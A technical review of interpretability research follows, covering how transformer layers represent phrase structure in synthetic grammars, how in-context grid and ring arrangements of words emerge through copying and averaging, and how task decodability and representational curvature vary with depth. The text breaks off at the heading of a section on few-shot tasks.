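9 → 3 3

8 → 1 2

8 → 3 3 1

One derivation is 12 ⇒ 9 8 ⇒ 3 3 8 ⇒ 3 3 1 2. The four tokens form a phrase of type 12, which consists of a 9 and an 8. To probe for phrases, an experimenter could save the state at the final "2" and train one classifier to predict the type of the smallest phrase containing it, here 8, and another to predict the type of the next larger phrase, here 12.

The tokens are ambiguous without more text. By the last rule, "3 3 1" could also be a complete 8, in which case the "2" starts a new phrase.

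If each rule has a probability, the grammar determines how often each string occurs. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) points out that such grammars, unlike Markov chains, can link tokens at any distance.

"Meaning" in these languages can only be the hidden variables that generated the text, which are which tokens belong together and what kind of unit they form. A token such as 12 refers to nothing, no string is true or false, and there are no facts like Cairo being in Egypt. This kind of meaning is closer to the syntax that researchers have found in pretrained models than to the sense of a word like "Georgia".

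### Seven levels of grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar has a root, five levels of phrases and one level of tokens. Each level below the root has three symbols, and each rule produces two or three symbols of the next level. Half the strings are longer than 247 tokens. The researchers trained 12-layer networks with the GPT-2 Small architecture to predict the next token, without giving them phrase labels.

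They then trained linear probes to identify the phrase around each token at every level. These probes read the last layer's states at all positions, with weights that depend on position but not on the text. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. The last column gives the first network's accuracy after Garg's adjustment, with the untrained network as the floor and 100 percent as the ceiling.

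| Phrases | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with relative positions | Untrained | GPT-2, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 100 | 100 | 71.3 | 100 |
| Second level | 97.6 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 95 |
| Third level | 94.3 | 94.8 | 44.6 | 90 |
| Fourth level | 88.4 | 92.9 | 59.1 | 72 |
| Largest | 85.9 | 93.5 | 68.6 | 55 |

The baseline score is high for the largest phrases because they are easy to guess from position. Three of the root's four rules start with the same symbol, so a probe that always predicts that symbol for the opening tokens is right about three quarters of the time. Scores adjusted for this baseline fall much more steeply from small phrases to large ones than the raw scores do. The decline is gentler in the network that encodes relative positions, where the adjusted score for the largest phrases is 79.

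Allen-Zhu and Li also probed each of the 12 layers and found that phrases closer to the root become readable only in deeper layers. But the smallest phrases are still perfectly readable at the last layer, so the larger ones don't replace them.

Information about a phrase is concentrated at its last token, the first position from which a decoder can attend to the whole phrase. Attention heads also tend to link the end of one phrase to the end of its neighbour. A parsing algorithm would need this link to join two phrases into a larger one, and the researchers take it as evidence that the network works like such an algorithm. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows by construction that attention can assemble phrases this way, layer by layer.

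One of their comparisons weakens this interpretation. They trained a version in which each head averages a fixed number of preceding tokens, regardless of the text. This version can't selectively attend to phrase ends, yet probes on it identified the largest phrases with 93.5 percent accuracy, as high as in the network with relative positions. Attention to the ends of phrases may help, but it isn't necessary for probes to identify them.

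Smaller phrases emerge before larger ones during training, much as they do across layers. After 2,500 steps, accuracy was 99.5 percent for the smallest phrases and 68.7 percent for the largest, the latter no better than in the untrained network. After 50,000 steps, accuracy for the largest had reached 80.5 percent. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) likewise reports that transformers learn dense grammars, which have many rules per symbol, one level at a time.

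### Hierarchical filtering

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) controlled how far the structure in the data reaches. Each sequence starts as a single root symbol. Every symbol splits into two, and after four rounds of splitting there are 16 tokens. Each pair of symbols has only one possible parent, so a complete sequence determines the whole tree.

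A filter, k, removes the upper part of this structure by drawing the symbols k levels below the root independently of one another, given the root. Everything further down is generated as usual. Apart from the influence of the root, tokens then depend on one another only within blocks of 2^(4−k) tokens. These blocks have four tokens when k = 2 and only one when k = 4.

For every version, belief propagation gives the exact probability of a hidden token by passing probabilities up the tree from the visible tokens and then back down to the hidden one. The researchers trained four-layer transformers that read in both directions, like BERT, to predict one hidden token. The networks' probabilities closely matched the exact ones. During training on unfiltered data, they first matched the version of the algorithm that includes only short-range structure, then the versions that include longer-range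 structure.

Small nonlinear probes were trained at different layers to name each token's ancestors in the tree. Their accuracy was high for ancestors up to the level matching the layer's number, and lower beyond it. After layer 2, for example, the probes identified a token's parent and grandparent more accurately than its higher ancestors.

The filter also provides a good control. Probes recovered only the two nearest ancestors from a network trained with k = 2, even at its last layer and on unfiltered test sequences. If the probes were computing the ancestors themselves, they should have done equally well on this network, which had the same architecture.

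The algorithm has to go up four levels and back down, but the network has only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that four layers can be enough if each token's state holds 28 numbers, because the network can then prepare the downward pass during the upward one. The states in their networks held 128 numbers. They present this construction as proof that a four-layer solution exists, and don't claim that the trained networks use it.

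The match between layers and levels also depends on the design, since the researchers chose four layers to fit four levels. When the task was to name the root, three-layer networks did about as well as four-layer ones, and only one-layer networks needed far more data.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found a less regular match between layers and grammar levels in a five-layer decoder trained on a five-level binary grammar. After layer 1, every second position encodes the parent of the pair that has just ended, while the positions in between still encode their own token. After layer 2, every fourth position encodes a symbol that covers four tokens. Layer 3 mostly continues the pattern, but in the first half of the sequence it partly encodes symbols expected only at layer 4.

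They also propose a measure that needs no labels, the average similarity between states a given number of tokens apart. If several positions encode the same large phrase, their states should be similar. In layer 4 of the small network, the relevant phrases' contributions to this similarity ended at distances of 2, 4 and 8 tokens, as the grammar predicts. Together, the phrases accounted for 55 to 95 percent of the similarity.

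When Gemma 2 9B processed ordinary text, similarity also extended over longer distances in deeper layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute this to features that stay active for longer, and removing such features reduced the similarity. But these features could represent a text's topic or style, so the result isn't evidence that deeper layers encode larger grammatical units.

### Sentences with different tree shapes

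If all trees have the same shape, the network can determine where each phrase begins and ends from position alone. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites a proof by Zhou and colleagues that the upward pass is then sufficient, because the downward pass reduces to a single final layer.

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* compares fixed and varying tree shapes. Its grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and the network must predict the last token of a sentence. In the varying version, each symbol splits into two or three with equal probability, which allows 1,872 tree shapes. The main tests use sentences in which every symbol splits into three, which make up about one in 8,000 of the varying training sentences.

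When all sentences had the same tree shape, the best prediction possible from k levels of rules could be read out right after layer k of a three-layer network. When tree shapes varied, the symbol for the largest phrase became readable around the middle layer of both the six-layer and 12-layer networks, and the prediction of the last token improved through the second half of the layers. In the 12-layer network, this improvement looked much the same on sentences with other tree shapes.

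Ambiguity explains why the task becomes harder. The last three tokens of a sentence may form one phrase, or the last two may form a phrase while the first belongs to the previous one. If the network can determine that all three belong together, about two tokens can complete the phrase, and the expected error is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it can't, the expected error rises by 0.75 × ln 2, to 1.21 nats. The networks stayed near the higher value early in training. They reached the lower one when the phrase before the last three tokens became readable, since a complete three-token phrase there makes it likely that the last three tokens also form a phrase.

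The exact method for such grammars is the inside-outside algorithm. It builds up all possible phrases from the tokens, including false ones, then works down from the top to discard those that don't fit the rest of the sentence. The two halves of the network look like these two passes. Three-layer networks never reached the best possible error on varying shapes, even with wider states and long training, which supports this reading. But the study used only probes, so it can't show that the second half of the network relies on the phrase symbols in the first.

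The largest phrase surprisingly appeared around the middle of both the six-layer and 12-layer networks. If its depth depended only on the number of steps required, it should appear at about the same layer number in both. The 12-layer network seems to spread the same work over more layers. It gained nothing from this, since its training curve was almost identical to that of the six-layer network.

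### Semantic roles in TRACE

*TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) uses a corpus called ABSynth25K, which comes closer to representing meaning. Its 25,000 sentences come from frames, which are event templates with roles such as agent, action and patient (the one acted on). A simple transfer frame might produce "noun2 verb3 noun5", where noun2 is the giver and noun5 is the thing given. The 9,000 words follow a realistic frequency distribution, and some tend to occur together. But the words are still only labels, so the corpus offers nothing comparable to the knowledge of dogs and postmen that helps a reader of English guess which one bites.

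The researchers trained decoders with one, two and three layers and tracked several measures during training, including the curvature of the loss, which reflects how sharply the error changes when the weights change, and the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, averaged over layers. Curvature fell as the dimension rose and levelled off, and the researchers treat the point where the two curves cross as the start of abstraction. The curves crossed at around step 5,000 in the three-layer model and after step 30,000 in the one-layer model. However, the two quantities have different units, so rescaling either curve would move the crossing. The exact steps are therefore less reliable than the conclusion that larger models settle earlier.

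They also estimated the mutual information between adjacent layers, with the same type of estimator that Chen and colleagues used for Information Emergence. They left these estimates out of their main results because the values were too unstable.

Probes for the roles give the most direct evidence about depth. The table shows their F1 scores in the three-layer model. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found). The third column gives the F1 score of a probe that always predicts the label, a comparison the researchers don't make. This calculation assumes that every example contains an action, as the perfect scores for "action" suggest.

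| Label | Share of examples | Always predicted | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent | 96% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Patient | 54% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Relation | 41% | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Location | 36% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Result | 24% | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Connector | 18% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

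Several labels become easier to read between layers 1 and 2, and layer 3 adds nothing. (The paper's captions assign these scores to the three layers of the large model, but its text assigns them to the three model sizes. If the text is right, the table says nothing about depth.)

The scores for "agent" are exactly what a probe would get by predicting an agent every time. The scores for "patient" are barely better, although precision rises from 58 to 65 percent between the first two layers, so the states contain some information about it. The clearest gains are for labels that match a class of words. For example, "relation" and "preposition" apply to the same number of examples and have identical scores at every layer. Aljaafari and colleagues derived both kinds of label from the names of the tokens, so the probes may be detecting prepositions and place words instead of roles.

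At around training step 5,000, probe confidence also dipped in layer 2 and rose in layer 3, which the researchers describe as a hand-off to the higher layer. By then, the model was already producing words with accurate roles. However, because the labels are so close to word classes, the shift is weak evidence that abstract roles moved to a higher layer.

A better test would use pairs such as "noun2 verb3 noun5" and "noun5 verb3 noun2", which contain the same words with the roles reversed. A probe on the last token's state would have to predict which noun is the agent, and it could succeed only if that state combined the words with their order.

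## What happens to familiar words when the context gives them a new role?

When a prompt arranges ordinary words in a new pattern, a language model's hidden states come to reflect that pattern. In one experiment, the states for "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of a ring in a late one. The model seems to have given the words new roles, but later experiments suggest that copying and averaging produce much of this effect, and that models often can't use the new pattern for a different task.

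### Words on a grid

The tokens of an artificial language have no meaning before training, so no earlier meaning competes with the roles that the grammar gives them. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied words that already have a meaning. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. To generate text, they started at one word, repeatedly stepped to a random neighbour above, below or beside it, and wrote down each word, as in "apple bird milk sand sun plane". Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, received only this text and had to continue it.

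At each layer, the researchers averaged each word's states over the latest 50 tokens. Each average has 4,096 numbers, so they used principal component analysis to plot the averages in two dimensions. The first is the direction along which the averages differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most. The words form no clear pattern while the prompt is short, but after enough steps they form the grid, most clearly in the deeper layers. Four other models, including two versions of Gemma 2, gave similar results.

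The researchers also placed words on a ring, with prompts that listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. "Apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides. Their states were still close at layer 6, as expected for two fruits, but almost opposite around layer 26. But the new arrangement was already readable at layer 10, where the two main directions of variation matched the coordinates of an ideal ring with cosine similarities of 0.94 and 0.93.

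Sixteen averages can differ in up to 15 independent directions, and a plot shows only two of them. The deeper layers may therefore still represent "apple" as a fruit in directions that these plots leave out.

### Dirichlet energy

To measure the fit without relying on plots, Park and colleagues calculated the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar states:

E = Σ over all i, j of A(i, j) × |h(i) − h(j)|²

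Here h(i) is the average state of word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each connection twice, once in each direction. For example, consider a path A–B–C where each state is a single number. If A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 2 × (1² + 1²) = 4. If they are at 0, 2 and 1, it is 2 × (2² + 1²) = 10, because B is farther from A.

The energy also falls if all the states shrink, and it is zero if they are identical. One remedy is to divide it by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of words, neighbours or not. That sum is 12 for both versions of the path, so the adjusted energies are 0.33 and 0.83. Park and colleagues also repeated their measurements with standardised states and found similar but noisier curves.

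They compared the energy with the model's accuracy, defined as the total probability the model gives to valid neighbours of the current word. As the prompt grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. With larger grids, this rise came only after longer prompts. The researchers concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. They suggested that it implicitly searches for low-energy states. The order of events fits this account but would also fit two separate processes that need different amounts of text.

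### Days of the week

Old and new roles conflict more when the model already represents the words in a strong structure. Earlier research found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a new, shuffled ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it.

At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The energy for the new ring fell only in the third and fourth components. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first, but with enough pairs they followed the new ring. The familiar meaning therefore still accounted for most of the differences between the states even when the new one determined most of the predictions. An experimenter who looked only at the first two components would have seen no effect of the context.

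### Could the model simply copy?

Any word that has followed "apple" in a walk must be its neighbour, so a model can get a valid answer just by repeating it. Park and colleagues considered this explanation. They calculated how well a perfect copier would do if it had to see a word once before it could answer. If each of the l words so far is a random choice among n, the chance that the current word has already appeared is

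1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

With 25 words, a copier that has to see the word once would reach 87 percent accuracy after 50 tokens, and one that has to see it twice would reach 60 percent. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, unlike that of either copier, and the researchers took this as evidence against copying. On hexagonal grids, Llama generally did worse than both copiers.

The comparison rules out only a perfect copier. A real copying circuit could need several examples and become more reliable as it sees more. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the grid task, treats copying curves only as a sign of when copying becomes possible.

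*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) tested copying directly by disabling attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, mainly induction heads, which do the copying, and the previous-token heads they depend on. The table gives approximate accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid and, where Arditi shows it, the effect on the plotted pattern.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
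|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 85% | – |
| 4 induction heads | 60% | – |
| 32 induction heads | 40% | Still present |
| 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% | – |
| 32 previous-token heads | 30% | Disrupted |

A random guess among the 16 words would be valid about 19 percent of the time. The fourth row is the most informative because the grid remains while accuracy falls by more than half. So a grid in the states is not enough for good predictions, and the model relies heavily on copying in this task.

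### How averaging can produce a grid

The disruption in the last row suggests that the grid comes from previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each state. In a walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so the state for "apple", averaged over many occurrences, contains some information about "apple" and some about each of its neighbours.

The path A–B–C shows why this produces the right layout. Suppose A, B and C start out of order, at positions 0, 2 and 1. Adding the average of its neighbours' positions to each word's own position moves A to 0 + 2 = 2, B to 2 + (0 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and C to 1 + 2 = 3. The words are now in order and evenly spaced, and the energy has dropped from 10 to 1. On this path, B ends up halfway between A and C wherever the three start. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They formed no pattern at first,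 but one round of mixing produced a clear 4 × 4 grid.

Individual states in Llama fit this explanation too. When "math" followed "plane", its state tended to lie between the averages for the two words. Arditi acknowledges that the calculation is much simpler than the model, since a real attention head transforms the information it moves instead of adding the whole previous state.

Mixing with the previous word also doesn't explain why the grid appears only after a long walk. Previous-token heads work from the start of a prompt, and Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 tokens, so mixing alone should produce the grid almost immediately.

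*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) gives a fuller account, in which every layer averages over the whole context. In the paper's simplified transformer, attention at each word goes to earlier occurrences of the same word, to its neighbours, to all words, or to the first token. As the prompt gets longer, each word's states settle around a value that depends only on the word. Each layer averages these values with those of their neighbours. Abrupt differences between adjacent words fade quickly, while differences that change gradually across the grid last longer. After many layers the gradual differences dominate, and these make a plot look like a grid. This explains why the pattern needs both many layers and a long prompt.

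The proof assumes these attention patterns and doesn't show why training produces them, although the researchers report that the patterns cover more than 70 percent of the attention connections in real models. The proof also leaves out the residual stream.

On this account, energy falls because of averaging, not because the model is minimising it. If the model were minimising energy, it could reach zero by making all the states identical, which it doesn't do. Yang and colleagues found that total energy fell across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but energy in the two smoothest directions rose.

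### Do the predictions depend on the grid?

The model could still use a pattern that arises from averaging. Park and colleagues tested this by changing the state of the last word so that its first two principal components matched those of another word. If the prediction depends on these components, the model should predict a neighbour of the other word. It did this 61 percent of the time on the ring and 57 percent on the grid, compared with 20 and 17 percent without the change. Matching three components raised the figures to 77 and 68 percent.

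These components therefore affect the output, but the test can't show that the model uses them as a position on a map. With only 16 words, two coordinates are nearly enough to identify each word. Later layers might treat the altered state as the other word, and induction heads could then copy what had followed that word earlier. A more specific test would leave some connections out of the prompt and check whether the altered state still leads to those neighbours.

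Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three directions that contained most of the grid pattern. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing three random directions had no effect. Disabling 32 copying heads (apparently the previous-token heads) reduced accuracy to 28 percent, and doing both reduced it to 20 percent. Ransome concludes that the pattern is part of how these heads help with the task. This middle position is reasonable, but the removed directions may also carry information about word identity that copying needs.

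Ransome also found that the grid lay in similar directions whenever the same words were in the same places, but in very different directions when the words were rearranged. Averaging predicts this change, because each word now mixes with different neighbours. A model with a general-purpose map of a grid might be expected to use the same directions each time.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the model copies and also infers the structure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that switched between a grid and a ring made of the same 16 words. When each made up half of the prompt, the model's states showed the grid and the ring in directions at right angles to each other. The researchers argue that copying would produce a single blended pattern. But averaging over both sets of neighbours might also leave the two patterns in different directions. A simulation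 like Arditi's could check this.

They also took the last state from a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. This moved the model's preference 60 percent of the way towards the grid at layer 16 and 99 percent at layer 30. Layer 30 is so close to the output that the inserted state already contains most of the prediction. From layer 26 on, the model even favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the word in the ring prompt. However, the grid prompt was 1,400 tokens long, so these neighbours had probably appeared next to the word there, and the inserted state could contain a copied answer.

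Their steering test is better evidence of a more general signal. The researchers took the average difference between grid and ring states and added it to the model's states on new ring prompts. At the highest strength, this moved the model's preference 45 percent of the way toward the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels moved it by 2 percent or less. But the vector had much less effect on neighbours that the prompt had not shown, so local copying still seems to supply many of the details.

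### Using the new roles later

In the original task, the model reads a word and immediately predicts one of its neighbours. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the new arrangement later or for another purpose. They tested Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion) on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words.

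The first experiment compared two versions of next-word prediction. In the immediate version, the walk was part of the model's response, so the model only had to continue it. In the delayed version, the walk was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, so several formatting tokens came between the last word and the answer. The models did well in the immediate version and poorly in the delayed one, but the states of the words in the walk reflected the arrangement about equally well in both. Walks of 1,500 tokens didn't help.

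Depth may be part of the reason. A later position can use a state from layer 26 only in layer 27 or above, so if the arrangement becomes clear late in the network, few layers remain for the answer position to use it. Copying would also be harder. In the immediate version, the model predicts from the last word's position, so an induction head can match that word directly, whereas in the delayed version the model must first bring the word, or the neighbours it has already found, to the answer position. Lepori and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but they suggest that making the new roles available to earlier layers might help.

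In the second experiment, called adaptive world modelling, the prompt follows the walk with examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two places below it, and then gives a new word. Words two places apart never appear side by side in the walk, so the model has to combine connections instead of just copying one.

All four open-weight models performed poorly. The best results highlighted in the paper are about 40 percent, for one-step and two-step rules on the 4 × 4 grid, which is hardly above what simple strategies achieve. For the one-step rule, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk gives 33 percent. For the two-step rule, the six examples and the new word use 13 of the 16 words, so guessing any of the remaining three also gives 33 percent.

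The models could often learn the rule itself. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some scored above 75 percent on the 4 × 4 grid. A word's state also reflected the arrangement less well in the examples than in the walk, so the new roles didn't fully carry over from one part of the prompt to the next.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that write out their reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the next word well. Some had partial success with one-step and two-step rules on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid explicitly. Preventing Gemini 2.5 Flash from reasoning sometimes improved its results, while restricting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning usually worsened its results.

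Lepori and colleagues reproduced Park and colleagues' main observation in different models, but their results show that a clear grid in the states doesn't mean the model can answer new questions about the grid. They call such states largely "inert", meaning readable but unused in answering a given prompt. That description may go slightly too far, because they inferred it from wrong answers and didn't alter the states to see what changed. A model could use the information but make mistakes in a later step.

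### Learning from other grids

The failure depends partly on the prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved puzzles before the final one in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, a reply that Park co-wrote. Each solved puzzle had its own walk, examples of the two-step rule and arrangement of words. Lepori and colleagues had tried three solved puzzles that all used the same arrangement, without success. When each puzzle had a different arrangement, accuracy rose in all nine models tested. It rose even when the solved puzzles used grids of a different shape from the final one.

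Some of this improvement comes from elimination. As the number of solved puzzles grew, the models more often chose one of the three words that the examples had not used. Shuffling the final walk destroys its information about neighbours, but the Qwen3 models were still almost as accurate. Larger closed models depended much more on the walk. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 percent accuracy with 32 solved puzzles and no written reasoning, and shuffling the walk clearly reduced its accuracy. Elimination alone would give at most about 33 percent, so this model must have used the arrangement.

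The solved puzzles didn't make the arrangement easier to read from the walk. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, a linear probe distinguishing neighbours from other pairs had an AUROC of 0.78 with no solved puzzles and 0.76 with 16. However, the information moved to different directions, and the arrangement was better reflected in the states of the words in the final puzzle's examples, where Lepori and colleagues had found that it faded.

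Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the models also relied on it more by removing the directions that the probe used and comparing the damage with that from removing random directions. In all 15 combinations of model and grid, removing the probe's directions did more damage relative to removing random ones when the model had 16 solved puzzles than when it had none. The difference was statistically significant in 12 of them.

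The evidence that solved puzzles increase a model's reliance on the probe's directions is stronger for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-4B on the 4 × 4 grid, the loss in the right answer's log probability from removing these directions barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.106. The relative damage increased only because the loss from removing random directions fell from 0.221 to 0.052. In Qwen3-14B, removing the probe's directions became more harmful on most of the grids.

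## Do synthetic tasks and natural text produce the same pattern over depth?

Synthetic tasks and natural text produce roughly the same pattern over depth. When researchers apply the same measure to both, the clearest effects of context usually appear between a third and just over half of the way through the layers. The details depend more on the format of the prompt than on whether its text is natural. A probe trained on synthetic input can also work on natural text, but in a test on 12 models it did so reliably only in the early layers. The agreement is still provisional because none of these experiments changes only the naturalness of the text.

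### Regression tasks in a small transformer

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song et al., 2025) begins with a 12-layer transformer trained on regression problems. Each input has 16 numbers, divided into four fixed sets of four, and only one set affects the output. Each prompt uses one set with new random weights and gives up to 20 examples. The task is the choice of set, which the prompt never states.

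Without noise, a model that has identified the set needs only four examples to solve for four weights, whereas a model that ignores the sets may need 16. The researchers could therefore tell from the model's errors whether it had identified the set.

In the trained model, the states at the outputs separated clearly by set from layer 5 onwards, a relative depth of 0.42. Earlier checkpoints show that the separation and the better method appeared together during training. One set separated from the others first, and the model began to solve problems from that set as four-number problems. Later all four sets separated, and the model solved problems from every set that way.

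The researchers also replaced states at layer 5 with the average state for one of the sets. The average for the correct set reduced the error, and the average for any other set raised it. Midway through training, when three of the sets still shared a cluster, swapping averages among those three made little difference. At both stages, the effect depended on which cluster the average came from, which is good evidence that later layers rely on the clusters.

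When tasks overlapped, however, the states separated by group but not by task. This model was trained on eight tasks in two groups of four, and the tasks in each group used the same eight input numbers. Han and colleagues suggest that language models may likewise fail to separate related tasks in natural text. They describe the model as converged, but they trained it for only 50 epochs, and a model with six non-overlapping tasks needed about 300 epochs to separate them all. Longer training might have separated the overlapping tasks too.

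States also overlapped when the model learned a mixture of linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression (a linear function with a bend at zero). The model solved all three well, using many of the same attention heads. It may need separate states only for tasks that require different processing. The overlap is less certain than the other results because the paper's appendix describes a different mixture, with polynomials and sine waves, and reports clear separation.

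### Task decodability in pretrained models

To compare this model with pretrained ones, Han and colleagues defined a score called task decodability. For each task, they ran 100 prompts and saved the state at the token just before the answer. They guessed each state's task by a majority vote among its ten nearest neighbours. If six of the ten came from prompts for AND, the guess was AND. Task decodability is the share of correct guesses.

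The experiments used two families of tasks, with six tasks in each. In one family, the model reads a sentence from the *Wall Street Journal* and gives its first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In the other, it reads two five-digit binary numbers and combines them digit by digit using AND, OR, XOR, NAND, NOR or XNOR. Each family also has a null task with random answers.

Only the part-of-speech tasks use natural text. The bitwise tasks are as artificial as the regression problems, but they can be compared with the part-of-speech tasks using the same pretrained model and the same measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, with four examples per prompt, decodability peaked at layer 15 of 32 for parts of speech and at layer 13 for bitwise tasks. These relative depths, 0.47 and 0.41, are close to each other and to the small model's 0.42, but that last figure marks where separation becomes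 clear, not where it peaks, so the near match is partly luck.

The scores themselves differed more, at 0.68 for parts of speech and 0.43 for bitwise tasks. Ambiguous prompts can't explain the lower score. Any two of the six operators give different outputs for at least a quarter of random digit pairs. Four examples contain 20 such pairs, so the chance that they fail to distinguish two given operators is at most 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. The model seems to miss a distinction that is clear from the prompt. States for XOR and XNOR mixed with those for the null task, as did states for adjectives and prepositions.

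Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy, and the same relation held in Llama-3.1-70B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Across OLMo-7B's training checkpoints, decodability and accuracy rose together gradually, without the small model's abrupt steps.

Han and colleagues then fine-tuned either the first or the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate test, they named the task in the prompt.

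| Llama-3.1-8B | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Bitwise: decodability | Bitwise: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

They conclude that early layers encode the task and later layers carry it out, so tuning the early layers helps more. The table gives this only moderate support. Tuning the last ten layers could not have changed decodability, which was measured at layers 13 and 15, before the tuned layers. It still raised bitwise accuracy by 40 points, so a model can improve a lot without its middle layers separating the tasks any better. Tuning the early layers also changes what every later layer receives, which gives it an advantage on almost any task.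 Tuning the middle ten layers as well would have been a useful comparison.

The last row shows that high decodability isn't enough either. Naming the task made the part-of-speech tasks almost perfectly decodable, but accuracy was still half of what early tuning reached. The researchers caution that a probe may simply detect the added words. With the operator named, the bitwise tasks were highly decodable even in the first layers.

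### The path from token to token

Task decodability needs a list of tasks, which a news article doesn't have. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, used a measure that works on any sequence. It treats the states of successive tokens at one layer as points on a path and asks how sharply the path turns:

step(k) = x(k+1) − x(k)

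curvature(k) = angle between step(k) and step(k+1)

straightening(l) = average curvature at the first layer − average curvature at layer l

Here x(k) is the state of token k. If three states lie on a line in order, the curvature is 0 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, if the states are unrelated points at equal distances from a common centre, the curvature is about 120 degrees, because the second step partly reverses the first. The idea behind the measure is that a straight path is easier to continue, so straightening might help a model predict the next token.

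The researchers tested Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers. For natural text, they used 600 passages from LAMBADA, a collection of stories in which readers need the whole passage to guess the last word. Straightening rose from the early layers, peaked in layers 15 to 25 and then declined. Shuffling the tokens within each passage greatly reduced the straightening.

The synthetic text consisted of random walks on a 6 × 6 grid of common words, similar to those of Park and colleagues. After up to 1,024 tokens, the model read a new five-word walk on the same grid. With a longer context, the path through these five words was straighter in layers 15 to 25, and the model gave higher scores to valid neighbours. Across five context lengths, average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbours and 0.87 with the gap between the scores of valid and invalid neighbours.

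These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because straightening and the scores both rise with context length, and two rising quantities usually correlate strongly over five points. For example, the numbers 1 to 5 and their squares have a correlation of 0.98.

In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) later found a much weaker link in natural text. They compared the curvature just before each token with the model's uncertainty about the next one. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the correlation peaked in the middle layers at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in uncertainty. They also found causal evidence by slightly shifting a middle-layer state within the plane of its last two steps. When these shifts increased curvature, uncertainty tended to rise too, while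 shifts in random directions had no reliable effect. Hosseini and colleagues didn't intervene on the grid walks, so it is unknown whether straightening affects predictions there.

They also tested whether the model simply copies, using a condition in which the five-word walk had already appeared once, early in the context. This did not change the straightening and changed the predictions only a little. The researchers take this as evidence that the model uses a learned map of the grid. But the grid has only 120 possible moves, counting both directions, so a walk of 1,024 words contains each move eight or nine times on average. One more occurrence would make little difference even to a model that only copied.

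A harder version of the grid task gives stronger evidence. Each of the 16 grid positions stood for a category, such as animals or food, and the text showed one of four words from that category, chosen at random. The researchers left certain word pairs out of the context, but the model still favoured these pairs when their categories were neighbours, and straightening also increased. Copying word pairs can't explain this, but copying at the level of categories could, because the model had already learned which words are animals.

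### Few-shot tasks and riddles

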